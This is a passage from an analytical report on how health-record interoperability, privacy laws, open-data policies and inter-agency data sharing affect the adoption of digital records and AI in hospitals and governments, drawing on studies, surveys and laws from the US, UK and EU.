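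Custom interfaces, which technicians build between two particular systems to translate one's fields and codes into the other's, have declined least. If every pair of n organisations needs its own interface, the region needs n(n − 1)/2 of them, which is 45 for ten organisations and 4,950 for a hundred. With a common format, each organisation needs only one connection, to the standard. Each additional organisation therefore makes custom interfaces more expensive relative to the standard.

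Matching records to patients is hard in the United States because the country has no national patient number. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 called for one, but Congress soon barred the health department from spending money on adopting it. Hospitals rely instead on names, birth dates and addresses, which people share, change and misspell. A shared identifier solves only the matching problem. England's National Health Service (NHS) has a national number, but *Physician experiences of electronic health record interoperability* (2025) found that doctors there still largely regard poor interoperability as a widespread problem. General practitioners were more positive, perhaps because they have more control over their own systems.

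Certified EHRs must support standards for the types of data in the Everson survey. Staff may still enter data that do not follow the standards, and the receiving software may make poor use of data that do. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Compared with users of athenahealth, users of Epic, the largest system in the survey, had 60 percent higher odds of ideal exchange of medication data, while users of eClinicalWorks had 63 percent lower odds. For notes from independent practices, the choice of software made no detectable difference.

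Everson and colleagues suggest that the problem may sustain itself. Software companies have little reason to build features for standardised data while such data are scarce, and a clinic's careful coding mostly benefits whoever receives the record next. They say demand from analytics and AI might break this cycle by making well-coded records more valuable. If so, AI adoption would help improve data readiness, and a forecast that treats readiness as fixed would be too pessimistic.

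### Hospitals that share with themselves

Exchange can also fail because a hospital does not want it. Miller and Tucker describe the Carolina eHealth Alliance, which competing hospital systems in Charleston, South Carolina, set up in 2011. It covered only emergency departments. A doctor had four hours to view an outside record and could not save it to the hospital's own system. The alliance's founder, Frank Clark, said the hospitals did not want anyone mining the data or trying to lure patients elsewhere.

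Miller and Tucker examined how common such reluctance was using a survey of 4,060 hospitals, mostly from 2007. Among hospitals that belonged to a system (a group under common ownership or management), 68 percent exchanged patient data electronically with other members. Only 17 percent of all hospitals exchanged data with outsiders. Each additional hospital in the same system and region raised the chance of internal exchange by about 2 percentage points and lowered the chance of external exchange by 0.7 points. Three extra hospitals would therefore reduce external exchange by about 2 points, from a base of 17 percent.

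Hospitals might have joined large systems in order to share data, in which case size would be partly a result of exchange. Miller and Tucker therefore used each system's size in 1994 as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Hospitals that merged before 1994 were probably not considering electronic exchange over the internet. Using this instrument, they estimated that each additional hospital in a system raised internal exchange and lowered external exchange by about 4 points.

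Other checks suggested that large systems shared less data externally because they competed for patients. Having more hospitals in the same system but in other regions did not significantly reduce external exchange. Larger systems were also no less likely to exchange data with insurers, which do not compete with them for patients, so worse technology is a less likely explanation. The effect on external exchange was stronger at hospitals whose patients had insurance that let them switch providers easily. Miller and Tucker call this evidence suggestive. The motive is harder to establish than the pattern because large systems in 1994 may have differed from others in lasting ways.

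ONC found that 53 percent of hospitals in systems routinely exchanged records with outsiders in 2023, compared with 22 percent of independent ones. These more recent figures do not necessarily contradict Miller and Tucker, who asked how exchange changes as a system grows within a region. ONC compared members with non-members and did not adjust for other differences between them. Since 2007, national and vendor networks have also made outside exchange easier for hospitals with the money and staff to join them. *Hospitals' adoption of intra-system information exchange*, which followed hospitals over time, found that they could share an average of 4.6 types of information inside their system but only 2.7 outside it. Some hospitals are probably still reluctant to share, but the independent hospitals now furthest behind are more likely to lack resources than a motive to share.

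### Privacy laws and the decision to buy

American hospitals have had to follow federal privacy rules under HIPAA since 2003, and many states have had their own privacy laws. In theory, these laws could help or hinder the use of digital records. Miller (2024), in *Privacy of Digital Health Information*, notes that patients who do not trust their doctors to keep their information private may avoid tests or conceal symptoms, so legal protection could make them more willing to accept electronic records. But a law that makes records harder to share also reduces the benefit of keeping them in a form other hospitals can read.

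*Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2009) found that the second effect was larger. State laws restricting the release of health information reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by more than 24 percent. An earlier version with the same title (Miller and Tucker, 2008) reports that about half the states had privacy laws covering hospitals by 2002. In a simple comparison of 2,910 hospitals, those in states with such laws were slightly more likely to have electronic records by 2005. But these states also tended to be richer and more populous, which could have encouraged adoption regardless of the law.

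Miller and Tucker therefore used two instruments that reflected how strongly a state's residents cared about privacy: the share who had joined the national Do Not Call list, which blocks telemarketers, and the state's opposition to Real ID, a federal scheme for driving licences. Neither should directly affect what software a hospital buys. With these instruments, the estimated effect of the laws turned negative, though it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

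Hospital privacy laws may slow adoption of digital records by weakening the influence of neighbouring hospitals. In states without such a law, one hospital's adoption made another hospital in the area about 7 percent more likely to adopt. Miller and Tucker found no such effect in states with a law. The attraction of buying software compatible with neighbours' systems was also about a third weaker there. As a check, they examined software that monitors intensive care patients, whose readings hospitals rarely share. The laws had no significant effect on its adoption, although the estimate was imprecise.

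This design isolates the effect of laws that exist because residents value privacy. Its main weakness is that these residents may also object to electronic records themselves. Hospitals in those states could then be slower to adopt them even without the law, and the method would wrongly attribute the delay to the law. The neighbour results make that less likely, since a general dislike of digital records would not obviously stop hospitals from responding to each other's choices.

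### Consent rules that came with money

*The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) examined health information exchanges, the regional organisations through which hospitals and clinics share records. It found that privacy rules alone could reduce the number of exchanges. But among states that offered incentives to create exchanges, only those that also required patient consent had a net increase in working ones. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the study used half-yearly data from 2004 to 2009 to compare how likely a local health care market was to have an exchange planned or running under different combinations of incentives and privacy law.

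The two findings are compatible. Both studies conclude that privacy rules without support discourage digital exchange, and Miller and Tucker did not examine what happens when a state adds funding. The studies also measured different things, since a hospital can buy an EHR without joining an exchange. A consent rule in a funded programme may even help, because it gives hospitals a clear procedure and patients a reason to accept the exchange. The funding also helps pay for the paperwork, whereas an unfunded restriction only adds costs.

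Adjerid and colleagues observed markets before and after laws changed, which helps separate the effects of the laws from permanent differences between states. But states may still have chosen their laws to suit conditions that were already developing. A state able to agree on both funding and consent rules may already have had hospitals, insurers and patient groups willing to cooperate. The evidence that combining the two helped is therefore weaker than the evidence that it did no general harm.

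Consent rules matter too. Opt-in rules let an exchange share a patient's records only after the patient agrees, while opt-out rules allow sharing unless the patient objects. *Opt-In Consent Policies* (2020) found that hospitals in opt-in states were more likely to report regulatory barriers in 2016, especially if their technology was less advanced. This is a correlation, and hospitals that report barriers do not necessarily exchange fewer records. Another study, described in EHRIntelligence's *Can State Policy Levers Catalyze Health Information Exchange Use?*, found that use of exchanges was 18 percent higher in states where data protection was less costly.

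Legal barriers to exchange have probably eased since the first of these studies. *Legal Barriers to the Growth of Health Information Exchange* (Mello, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the previous decade and concluded that several developments had reduced these barriers, though differences between states' consent rules remained a problem. An estimate from 2005 is therefore a poor guide to how much privacy law slows exchange today. It is better evidence that a law can slow the purchase of a technology by making one of its uses harder, even when the law does not mention the technology.

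### A ban on withholding records

With the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress tried to overcome hospitals' and software companies' reluctance to share records. The act prohibits information blocking, meaning practices that are likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban does not cover practices that another law requires, and the rules allow exceptions for purposes such as privacy and security. The act therefore leaves legal barriers to sharing in place. A hospital can still withhold a record, for example, if state law requires the patient's consent and the patient has not given it.

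Enforcement came slowly. The detailed rules took effect only in April 2021. From September 2023 the health department's inspector general could fine software developers and exchange networks up to $1 million per violation. Penalties for hospitals began in mid-2024, more than seven years after the act, and take away part of a hospital's annual increase in Medicare payments. The department had publicised no fines by September 2025, when it announced a crackdown.

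The share of hospitals that routinely exchanged records rose from 29 to 43 percent between 2021 and 2023, just after the rules took effect. This is weak evidence that the ban worked. The ban applied to the whole country at once, so no hospitals were left outside it for comparison, and national networks were growing at the same time. Hospitals also faced no federal penalty in those years, though some may have changed their behaviour in anticipation of one.

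### One agreement for many networks

The Cures Act also led to the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), a set of rules that lets members of one health information network request records from members of another. Without it, a hospital may have to join several networks to reach all the providers its patients use. ONC published the framework in January 2022, and the first approved networks began exchanging data in late 2023.

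Hospitals have joined quickly, though fewer have joined than said they would. In the survey by Patel and colleagues, participation rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025. Another 37 percent planned to join, according to ONC's *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals' Awareness of and Plans to Participate* (2026). But in 2023, 64 percent of hospitals said they planned to join, so at least about a third of that group had not done so two years later.

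The hospitals joining TEFCA, the US framework for exchanging health records nationwide, are mostly those that were already well connected. Participation was 51 percent among members of multi-hospital systems and 25 percent among independent hospitals, and 30 percent of the independents had never heard of TEFCA. About half of the hospitals already in a national network took part, compared with 10 percent of those in neither a national nor a regional network. That last group made up only 7 percent of hospitals, but it would gain the most new connections by joining.

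TEFCA mainly addresses data arrival, the first step in the Everson simulations. Those simulations suggest that success at this step would raise the share of family physicians with ideal exchange of medication data by only 1 to 8 percentage points. TEFCA could therefore reach nearly every hospital and still do little for a predictive model that needs coded, reconciled medication histories. Forecasters interested in that use would learn more from the integration figures, which have hardly changed since 2022.

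### Europe's staged deadlines

The European Union's Health Data Space regulation (Regulation 2025/327) covers formats, access and patients' rights together. It came into force on 26 March 2025, almost three years after the European Commission proposed it. It distinguishes between primary use, which is treating the patient the records describe, and secondary use, such as research, policymaking and the training and testing of algorithms, including AI systems.

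For primary use, EHR systems sold in the EU will have to support a common European exchange format. For secondary use, organisations that hold health data will have to make them available to applicants with a permit from a national health data access body. Patients will have a right to opt out. The adopted regulation phases in these obligations.

| From 26 March | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The regulation applies in general, and the Commission must have adopted its main technical rules |
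| 2029 | Exchange of patient summaries and electronic prescriptions; secondary use of most types of data |
| 2031 | Exchange of medical images, laboratory results and discharge reports; secondary use of the remaining types, such as genomic data |

The regulation may eventually provide a better natural experiment than the American ban because its deadlines differ by type of data. If exchange of prescriptions rises after 2029 but exchange of laboratory results does not rise until 2031, the rules will be the most likely explanation. Researchers could also compare countries that had already connected their records, which would have less to gain, with countries that had not.

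In a forecast of AI in European hospitals, the dates are more useful as lower limits than as predictions. A developer who needs records from many hospitals in several countries may be largely unable to get them until 2029, unless national law already provides a way. After that, access will still depend on whether the national bodies have enough staff to process applications and whether the data is usable once a permit is granted. In the United States, hospitals faced no penalties for information blocking until more than three years after the rules took effect. A similar delay would push full European compliance for laboratory results well into the 2030s.

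## Government data opened to the public or linked between agencies

Europe's health data rules will take years to show results, but since the 2000s governments have been removing other barriers by publishing data for anyone to reuse and letting agencies see one another's records. The published data consists mostly of maps, statistics, public registers and measurements, because privacy law keeps out records about individual patients and claimants. Opening this data can show what happens when access improves, but it would not help a welfare agency find out how much a pensioner has saved.

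### A forecast of three trillion dollars a year

The United States launched Data.gov, its open-data website, in May 2009, and that December told each agency to publish at least three "high-value" datasets. The best-known estimate of what open data might be worth came in 2013, when McKinsey's *Open data* suggested that it could generate more than $3 trillion a year in additional value in seven sectors alone, or about 4 percent of world output that year.

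Like RAND's forecast for electronic health records, this was an estimate of what could happen, without a probability. For it to come true, governments had to publish usable data and other people had to do something valuable with them. Researchers have since measured the publication of government data much better than their use.

### How much governments have opened

The Open Data Barometer, a project of the World Wide Web Foundation, looked for 15 kinds of dataset, such as land registers and government budgets, in each of 115 countries. According to the Web Foundation's *Global Report* on the fourth edition, from 2017, governments collected 97 percent of these datasets in some form, but only 7 percent were fully open. The first edition also found 7 percent, but it covered fewer countries, so the share may have risen in the original group.

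Just over half of the datasets were machine-readable, and about a quarter had a licence that let people reuse them freely. Adding such a licence costs very little, and if governments had done so for the datasets that already met every other condition, the open share would have risen from 7 to 15 percent.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, uses a different list of 82 high-value datasets in ten categories. On average, its members had opened 47 percent of them in 2023. In 2025 the average was 57 percent, according to the OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026). Neither figure includes the United States, which has no data in the index.

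| Share of high-value datasets open, OECD average | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 67% | 74% |
| Geospatial data | 67% | 73% |
| Health and social welfare | 42% | 53% |
| Government finances and accountability | 27% | 38% |
| Companies | 31% | 34% |
| All ten categories | 47% | 57% |

At five points a year, these countries would need most of another decade to open the rest, and probably longer because the remaining data are often sensitive. Only 9 percent publish senior officials' declarations of interests as open data. The data in these declarations are simple, so the obstacle is more likely political than technical.

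Open datasets are not always easy to use. OECD's *Open access to high-value datasets* reports that 88 percent of the high-value datasets open in the 2023 survey came in open formats and 79 percent were up to date. Fewer than half had good metadata (a description of what the data contain) or an application programming interface (API), which lets software fetch data automatically. By 2025, 49 percent of open high-value datasets had an API. Since 57 percent of high-value datasets were open, this suggests that software could fetch only about 28 percent of all high-value datasets (49 percent of 57 percent) without someone downloading a file. This is a bigger problem for an AI system that needs fresh data every day than for a researcher who needs the data once.

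Openness can also decline. OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026) scores countries' open-data policies from 0 to 1. Between 2023 and 2025 the average rose from 0.48 to 0.53, but Canada fell from 0.60 to 0.48, and Sweden, Ireland and Slovenia each lost about 0.05. An S-curve, which only rises, is a poor model of openness because an agency can stop updating a public file whenever its budget or minister changes, whereas a hospital that has bought an electronic record system rarely returns to paper.

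### Who uses the data

Only 11 of 35 OECD countries evaluate the economic effects of their open data, nine evaluate the effects on the public sector, and four evaluate the social effects. In 2017 the Barometer's researchers scored the impact of open data out of ten. The average score for making government more efficient and effective was 1.2. Among the ten leading countries, the average was 7.1 for helping entrepreneurs, 4 for the economy as a whole and 1.9 for including marginalised groups.

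Europe's own index shows much better results. European Union countries average 86 percent for maturity, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *2025 Open Data Maturity Highlights*. Impact is the weakest of the four dimensions, averaging 82 percent, and the part of it that covers evidence of actual benefits averages 77 percent (Page, Behrooz and Presse, *2025 Open Data Maturity Report*, 2025).

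These scores rest on governments' answers to a questionnaire, so they partly measure how well a country documents reuse. A low score may mean that few people use a country's data, or only that the government doesn't track its use. Germany gained 21 points on impact in one year, mainly by starting to monitor the reuse of high-value datasets and by reporting new collaborations and examples. Sweden lost 7 points after it stopped tracking reuse. Finland has no national process for monitoring reuse, yet in the 2023 OECD survey it had opened 76 percent of its high-value datasets, the third-highest share.

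Governments that monitor reuse mostly count visits and downloads, or keep public lists of applications that people have built. One substantial example is Entur, a Norwegian state company that combines live data from public transport operators and publishes them in standard formats, which developers use to build travel apps. Lithuania's economy ministry used a model, rather than a count of sales, to estimate that open data create a market worth about €566 million, or 1.2 percent of national output. This share is much smaller than McKinsey's 4 percent, though the two figures measure different things.

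Without better evaluations, forecasters cannot tell how much of the predicted $3 trillion was realized. The publication figures show that one of the forecast's conditions was far from met four years later, and only about half met in the OECD by 2025.

### A law that waited six years for instructions

The OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019, requires US federal agencies to make their data open by default and to keep a comprehensive inventory of it. The act gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, until July 2019 to tell agencies how to build the inventories.

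The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that OMB had missed the deadline for issuing guidance. GAO's *Open Data* (2020) recommended that OMB issue it, and GAO reported in December 2021 that agencies were still waiting. OMB issued the guidance on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It remained in effect after the change of administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025).

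All 24 of the large agencies that GAO examined in 2020 had data inventories on their websites, although GAO found little information on how regularly they updated them. OMB also had to publish a report on agencies' compliance every two years from January 2020. In March 2025, it told GAO that it had no progress to report on the recommendation to publish one, so there was no full official account of how well agencies had complied with the law.

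OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025) tells agencies to keep their data in open formats and to list all their data assets. The act defined data as any recorded information, but OMB narrowed the duty to structured data, such as tables and databases. The Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026) explains that agencies also have "reasonable discretion" to decide whether a collection is structured enough to count. This limit is poorly suited to AI, because agencies may now leave out the reports, letters and recordings that generative models can use.

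Data.gov is a directory and generally does not store the data it lists. Agencies keep the files on their own websites, and the act does not require them to leave the files there. Some agencies have acted on OMB's guidance. According to its *Open Data* page, the National Archives published its open data plan in August 2025, seven months after OMB's memorandum.

The American ban on information blocking had a similar delay. Forecasters who assume that access changes when a law is signed will often be several years early.

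### Satellite images and gold

The best causal evidence that public data change what people do comes from mining. NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972, and its images of the earth's surface helped geologists spot promising rock formations over large areas. Mining companies could use the images to decide where to send their crews.

In *The Private Impact of Public Data* (2022), Nagaraj compared how often companies found significant gold deposits before and after Landsat mapped each region, with regions still without images as the control group. Technical failures interrupted the mapping and clouds spoiled many pictures, as an earlier draft, *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (2015), describes. Some regions therefore got usable images years before others, for reasons unrelated to the gold beneath them.

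Landsat satellite maps nearly doubled the rate of significant gold discoveries. They also raised the market share of new entrants, small exploration companies called juniors, from about 10 to 25 percent. If a set of regions had 100 discoveries before mapping and 200 afterwards, juniors' discoveries would rise from 10 to 50 and those of established companies from 90 to 150, so both groups would find more gold. Nagaraj argues that public data make it easier for newcomers to take part by reducing the uncertainty of investing.

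The main threat to this result is that NASA may have mapped promising regions first. Cloud cover helps address this because it does not depend on where the gold is. Cloudy regions may differ from clear ones, for example by having more forest, but the comparison over time removes differences that stay constant. The estimate would be wrong only if exploration in cloudy regions was already following a different trend from exploration in clear ones.

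Mining companies had geologists, capital and a strong financial reason to use the images, so this is close to the best case for public data. A benefits office with a new dataset has much less expertise, money and incentive to use it. The images were also new information, and most users had to pay for them until 2008, so the study is better evidence for the value of having data than for the value of removing a fee or a legal restriction.

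The US Geological Survey made its archive of Landsat satellite images free in 2008. Before then, it charged about $600 for a typical recent image, and in 2001, its best year, it distributed about 25,000. In the first full year after the change, users downloaded more than a million, about 40 times as many. The increase in downloads overstates the growth in useful work, because users who no longer had to pay for each image could take a whole series instead of choosing one good image.

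Free access to the whole series of Landsat images made new kinds of work possible. In 2013 Matthew Hansen and colleagues mapped changes in the world's forests from about 650,000 Landsat images, which would have cost roughly $390 million at the old price. Free access also increased the quantity and quality of scientific research that used the images, and it helped scientists with fewer resources the most. Geography Realm's *What are the Benefits of Landsat’s Current Free and Open Policy?* describes how the European Union later made data from its own Copernicus satellites free.

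### Proteins and weather

Some of AI's best-known scientific successes relied on two other public datasets. The Protein Data Bank began in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, with seven structures. Each entry records the positions of a protein's atoms in a common format that curators have maintained and revised ever since. Leading journals came to require authors to deposit their structures, so researchers contributed even when they gained little from it.

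By 2020 the Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 protein structures. Google DeepMind used them, together with large databases of protein sequences, to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In a contest that year to predict structures that laboratories had determined but not published, AlphaFold 2's predictions were often about as accurate as the laboratory results. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

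ERA5 is an hourly record of the world's weather since 1940, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The underlying observations come from ships, balloons, ground stations and satellites, with instruments that changed over the decades and gaps in different places. To reconcile them, ECMWF runs one modern forecasting model over the whole period and keeps correcting it with the observations from each moment. This produces a consistent picture of the atmosphere on a grid of about 31 kilometres, so users don't have to reconcile the different data formats themselves.

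Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 39 years of ERA5, a public record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues reported that GraphCast beat ECMWF's leading conventional forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. ECMWF put its own AI model into daily operation alongside the conventional one in February 2025, about six years after releasing the ERA5 record from 1979 onwards. That is quick for a public institution. Nobody had to negotiate access to the data, and forecasters could check the new model against the actual weather every day.

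In both cases, the slow work of preparing the data was finished before the AI was developed. If protein scientists had only started to agree on a data format in 2018, AlphaFold could not have appeared in 2020. Institutions that put their records in order may therefore benefit from methods that do not yet exist, though this benefit is hard to include in a business case.

### What the successes leave out

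The protein and weather examples, like the histories of motors and barcodes, were chosen because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often a well-kept public dataset leads to a useful AI system. Estimating that rate would require a list of all the datasets standardised for decades, including those that led to nothing, and a count of the successes. The OECD's 82 high-value datasets could be a starting point, but most governments do not evaluate what becomes of them.

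The two fields were also unusually favourable for AI. An atom's position and the air pressure over Paris mean the same thing in every country, whereas "income" or "disability" can mean something different in each agency. Weather observations do not raise the issue of patient consent. Both fields also had an accepted test of whether a prediction was right. A hospital predicting next month's readmissions has only a partial test, because its staff may act on the prediction and so change the outcome.

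These cases suggest that when a prediction depends on precise measurements from many sources, somebody has to reconcile them, and it helps if that has already been done. They do not prove that AI in general needs standardised data. Language models learned mainly from web pages and books that nobody had put into a common structure. Their developers filtered the text, but did not need its authors to agree on codes or fields.

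### Records that agencies share

Personal records need a different policy because governments cannot simply publish them. In 2025, 30 of 36 OECD countries had a shared system through which agencies could exchange data, and in 23 of those 30, more than half of central government institutions used it. Local governments, which run many welfare services, used these systems less.

These systems do not have to create a central database. Japan's network carries specific items between the agencies that hold them and stores no personal information itself. Italy's platform connects more than 9,000 public and private bodies and logs each exchange. It can check some people's eligibility for benefits without asking them for documents, and the Dutch reform has a similar aim.

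Agencies do not always use the connections between their data systems. OECD researchers attribute some of the resistance to data sharing to the agencies themselves, which may lose part of their role if they share. In social protection, linking data to improve the delivery of benefits is still uncommon. Like competing hospital systems, agencies are reluctant to share data, although they are protecting their responsibilities rather than their share of patients.

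### The American order on information silos

In the United States, the rules on linking government data changed far more abruptly. On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on eliminating "information silos". It told agency heads to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records and to share data within and between agencies, as far as the law allowed. Agency heads had 30 days to withdraw or change internal guidance that hindered this. The order also sought data from state programmes that receive federal money.

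The administration gave fraud, overpayment and duplication as its reasons. GAO estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, and auditors had long urged agencies to compare records before paying people. A benefits office without access to death records may keep paying people who have died.

Agencies began sharing data within weeks. In April the tax service agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of certain people under investigation, and in August it supplied about 47,000 of the more than one million requested. By late May the immigration service had connected its system for checking legal status to Social Security records, so that state officials could check the citizenship of many people at once. In June the health department gave the Department of Homeland Security data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health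 insurance for people on low incomes.

Opponents objected that people had given the information for another purpose. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally requires an agency to get a person's consent before disclosing their record, but it has many exceptions. A 1988 amendment requires agencies to sign written agreements for many matching programmes and to verify a match before they cut someone's benefits. Privacy groups also warned that joined records are a larger target for hackers, and that old citizenship data could wrongly flag people who had since become citizens. The Dutch bill tries to keep data from being used for a new purpose by separating outreach from enforcement.

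US courts ruled both for and against data sharing between agencies in 2025. In June the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting unit, use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In August a federal judge in California barred immigration authorities from using Medicaid data from 20 states that had sued, but in December the same judge let them use some basic details, such as addresses. In November a judge in Washington stopped the tax service from sharing addresses, finding that doing so was probably unlawful.

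The executive order could not repeal any statute, but it changed guidance and what senior officials were willing to approve, which was enough to get data moving. Part of the apparent legal barrier was therefore habit and caution, which can disappear in weeks. The statutes remained, and people used them as grounds to sue. Forecasters should estimate the statutory part of the barrier separately from the part due to habit and caution.

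The episode provides little evidence about AI itself. Comparing addresses or checking citizenship needs only a lookup, and the order applied to every agency at once, so it left no unaffected group for comparison. The Medicaid ruling did create one by protecting only the states that had sued, but those states differ from the others in their politics and in how they run their programmes.

Faster access may also make the data less complete. Across OECD countries, about 52 percent of people trust public institutions to use their personal data only for legitimate purposes. If immigrants stop filing tax returns or enrolling their children in Medicaid because they fear where the information will go, the linked records will cover fewer people.

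### The British route

In 2014 the British government began talks with privacy groups and other organisations about wider data sharing, and Parliament passed the Digital Economy Act in April 2017. Public bodies could use the main new powers from 2018, once codes of practice were in place. The act lets specified bodies share data for specified purposes, including reducing fuel poverty, recovering debts, fighting fraud and doing research. Ministers need Parliament's approval to add to the list of public-service purposes, and the research power excludes health and adult social care bodies.

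Narrow powers can still support a large programme. Since the winter of 2022, the government has matched benefit records with property data to find low-income households in England and Wales with high energy costs. Most of them receive the Warm Home Discount, a rebate on their electricity bill, without applying. The matching began eight years after the discussions started. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank could not do the same for its pensioners.

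The next step is a National Data Library, which the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election as a way to bring research data together and support public services. In January 2025 the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended choosing at least five important public datasets to open to AI researchers and companies. The government set aside money for the library that June but had not opened it a year after taking office.

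The American method was years faster for a single data match. But when an AI tool takes three years to build and test and then needs new records every week, how long the permission is likely to last matters as much as how soon it is granted. An agency has less reason to start such a project under an access rule that a judge can suspend or the next president can withdraw than under a narrower rule that Parliament has approved.

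## What public bodies say is holding them back

Several auditors, consultancies and research groups have asked public bodies what is holding back their use of AI, and the bodies often name data as an obstacle. How often this happens depends on who asked, how they worded the question and which answers they offered.

### Skills, money and law ahead of data

In autumn 2023, Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) surveyed 89 government bodies, including the main departments, and 87 replied. The NAO's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* reports that 62 percent agreed a lack of available or good-quality data was a barrier to implementing AI, making it the fourth most common of the 13 barriers listed. The top three were difficulty recruiting or keeping people with AI skills and a lack of funding, both at 70 percent, and uncertainty about legal liability, at 67 percent.

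Respondents were also more likely to disagree that data was a barrier (21 percent) than that skills were (7 percent). The NAO asked separately how important various kinds of central support would be. Half the bodies rated help with data access and quality as very important, which put it eighth of 11. Sharing knowledge about AI came first, at 74 percent.

Few of the bodies thought they had no use for AI. Only 23 percent said a lack of clear opportunities was a barrier, and 15 percent said the same of a lack of demand from senior leaders. A tax office with millions of case files has more obvious uses for AI than a roofing company, and when the US Census Bureau surveyed American firms in the winter of 2023–24, the most common reason they gave for not using AI was that it did not apply to their business.

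People already working on business transformation rank data much higher as an obstacle to AI adoption. In a survey of more than 200 professionals, reported in the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Data quality & availability top list of AI adoption barriers*, 52 percent named data quality and availability as the biggest obstacle. Data problems matter mainly to organisations that have already decided they want AI, and many firms never make that decision.

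The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, a 2025 review of use cases and earlier research, also puts skills first. It finds data problems of different kinds in nearly every function of government. Some records, especially in the courts, exist only on paper. Agencies can often repair poor records with enough time and work. Sharing data is harder because of unclear rules, approvals that take months and, less often, contracts in which governments have signed away the right to reuse their data. The review is not fully independent of the British survey, since it cites the NAO's 70 percent figure as evidence of the skills gap.

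American officials have similar complaints. The GAO reported in July 2025 that federal agencies struggled to comply with federal policies, to get enough technical resources and money, and to keep their own rules on generative AI up to date. The OECD also cites a 2024 survey in which only 20 percent of state chief information officers were even slightly confident that their technology staff had the expertise for generative AI.

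### What Capgemini's 21 percent measures

The consultancy Capgemini surveyed 350 public organisations in 13 countries in December 2024 and January 2025, questioning one person from data or IT and one from another department at each. Only 21 percent of the organisations said they had the data they needed to train or fine-tune AI models, according to the Capgemini Research Institute's *Data foundations for government* (2025).

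The figure does not support that prediction. Most public bodies that use generative AI buy a model that someone else has trained, and they need no training data of their own to use it as a general assistant or to work with documents. The 21 percent is more relevant to predictive models that an agency builds from its own records.

Capgemini also asked what limited the wider adoption of generative AI, but its published list of answers does not include data quality, data availability or skills. The table compares Capgemini's list with the NAO's.

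| Barrier | NAO, 2023 | Capgemini, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skilled staff | 70% | not listed |
| Lack of money | 70% | 66% |
| Unclear legal liability | 67% | not listed |
| Lack of available or good data | 62% | not listed |
| Inaccurate or untrusted output | 57% | 74% |
| Security and privacy | 56% | 79% |
| Rules on where data must stay | not listed | 71% |
| No clear opportunity to use AI | 23% | not listed |

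Several surveys count security or privacy as a data problem. In a survey of nearly 500 senior government executives by the consultancy EY (2025), 62 percent named data privacy and security as barriers to adopting digital solutions. The NAO's figure for data is also 62 percent, but the two figures measure different things. For example, an agency with well-organised records may worry more about a leak than one with disorganised records.

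### A government's view of its own data

The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) draws on more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations. Only 27 percent believed their data infrastructure gave them a comprehensive view of their operations, and 70 percent said their data was not well coordinated and interoperable. In a separate survey, 76 local authorities gave managing and using data the lowest score of any area of digital maturity.

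The review concludes that fragmented data holds back AI, but these questions were about the data and did not measure AI use. Its account of what causes the fragmentation is more useful. Old systems at the tax authority need extra software before they can share data, and suppliers charge councils high prices to connect to their systems. Some organisations also resist sharing. Defra, the environment department, reported that some of its associated public bodies regard their data as their own property.

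Staff sometimes work around such obstacles. The Department for Education wanted to see school attendance in real time, but sharing data between schools was difficult, so the department got the data from the schools' software suppliers.

### Sorting the causes

The 13 challenges that Nikiforova and colleagues identified help to organise these complaints. The researchers searched two academic databases for work on AI and data in the public sector, screened 213 papers and kept 43. They extracted an initial list of challenges and asked 21 experts to comment on it. In response, they merged and reworded items and added new ones, such as environmental sustainability, but removed none.

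They then divided the challenges into three groups:

- **Technological:** finding suitable data, poor data quality, limited computing power and storage, inflexible systems, and opaque algorithms.
- **Organisational:** weak governance, poor fit between human and machine judgment, unclear accountability for decisions, and limited knowledge of data and AI.
- **Environmental,** meaning outside the organisation: reluctance or legal barriers to sharing between agencies, security and privacy, cost, and energy use.

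Grouping obstacles as internal or external helps identify who could remove them. An agency can clean its own files or train its staff, but it cannot change the law or make another agency share records. External obstacles may last longer, though a single decision can remove one for many agencies at once, as the American order on information silos partly did. Internal obstacles tend to disappear one agency at a time, which would make progress more gradual.

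Nikiforova and colleagues also noted which pressures shape each challenge: laws and funding rules, professional standards, or a tendency to copy other organisations. These pressures help explain why a problem can persist even when a technical solution exists. For example, an agency may keep an old system because its peers do.

The taxonomy cannot show how common or serious each challenge is. The search selected papers about data, so data problems were bound to appear, but the list also includes skills, cost and energy. Nikiforova and colleagues leave the relative importance of the challenges, and how they change over time, to later research.

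### Why a stated barrier is not a measured delay

The bodies in the NAO survey could agree with any number of the 13 barriers listed, and on average they agreed with about six. The NAO did not ask them which one mattered most. If one barrier determines the pace of progress, removing the other five would achieve little.

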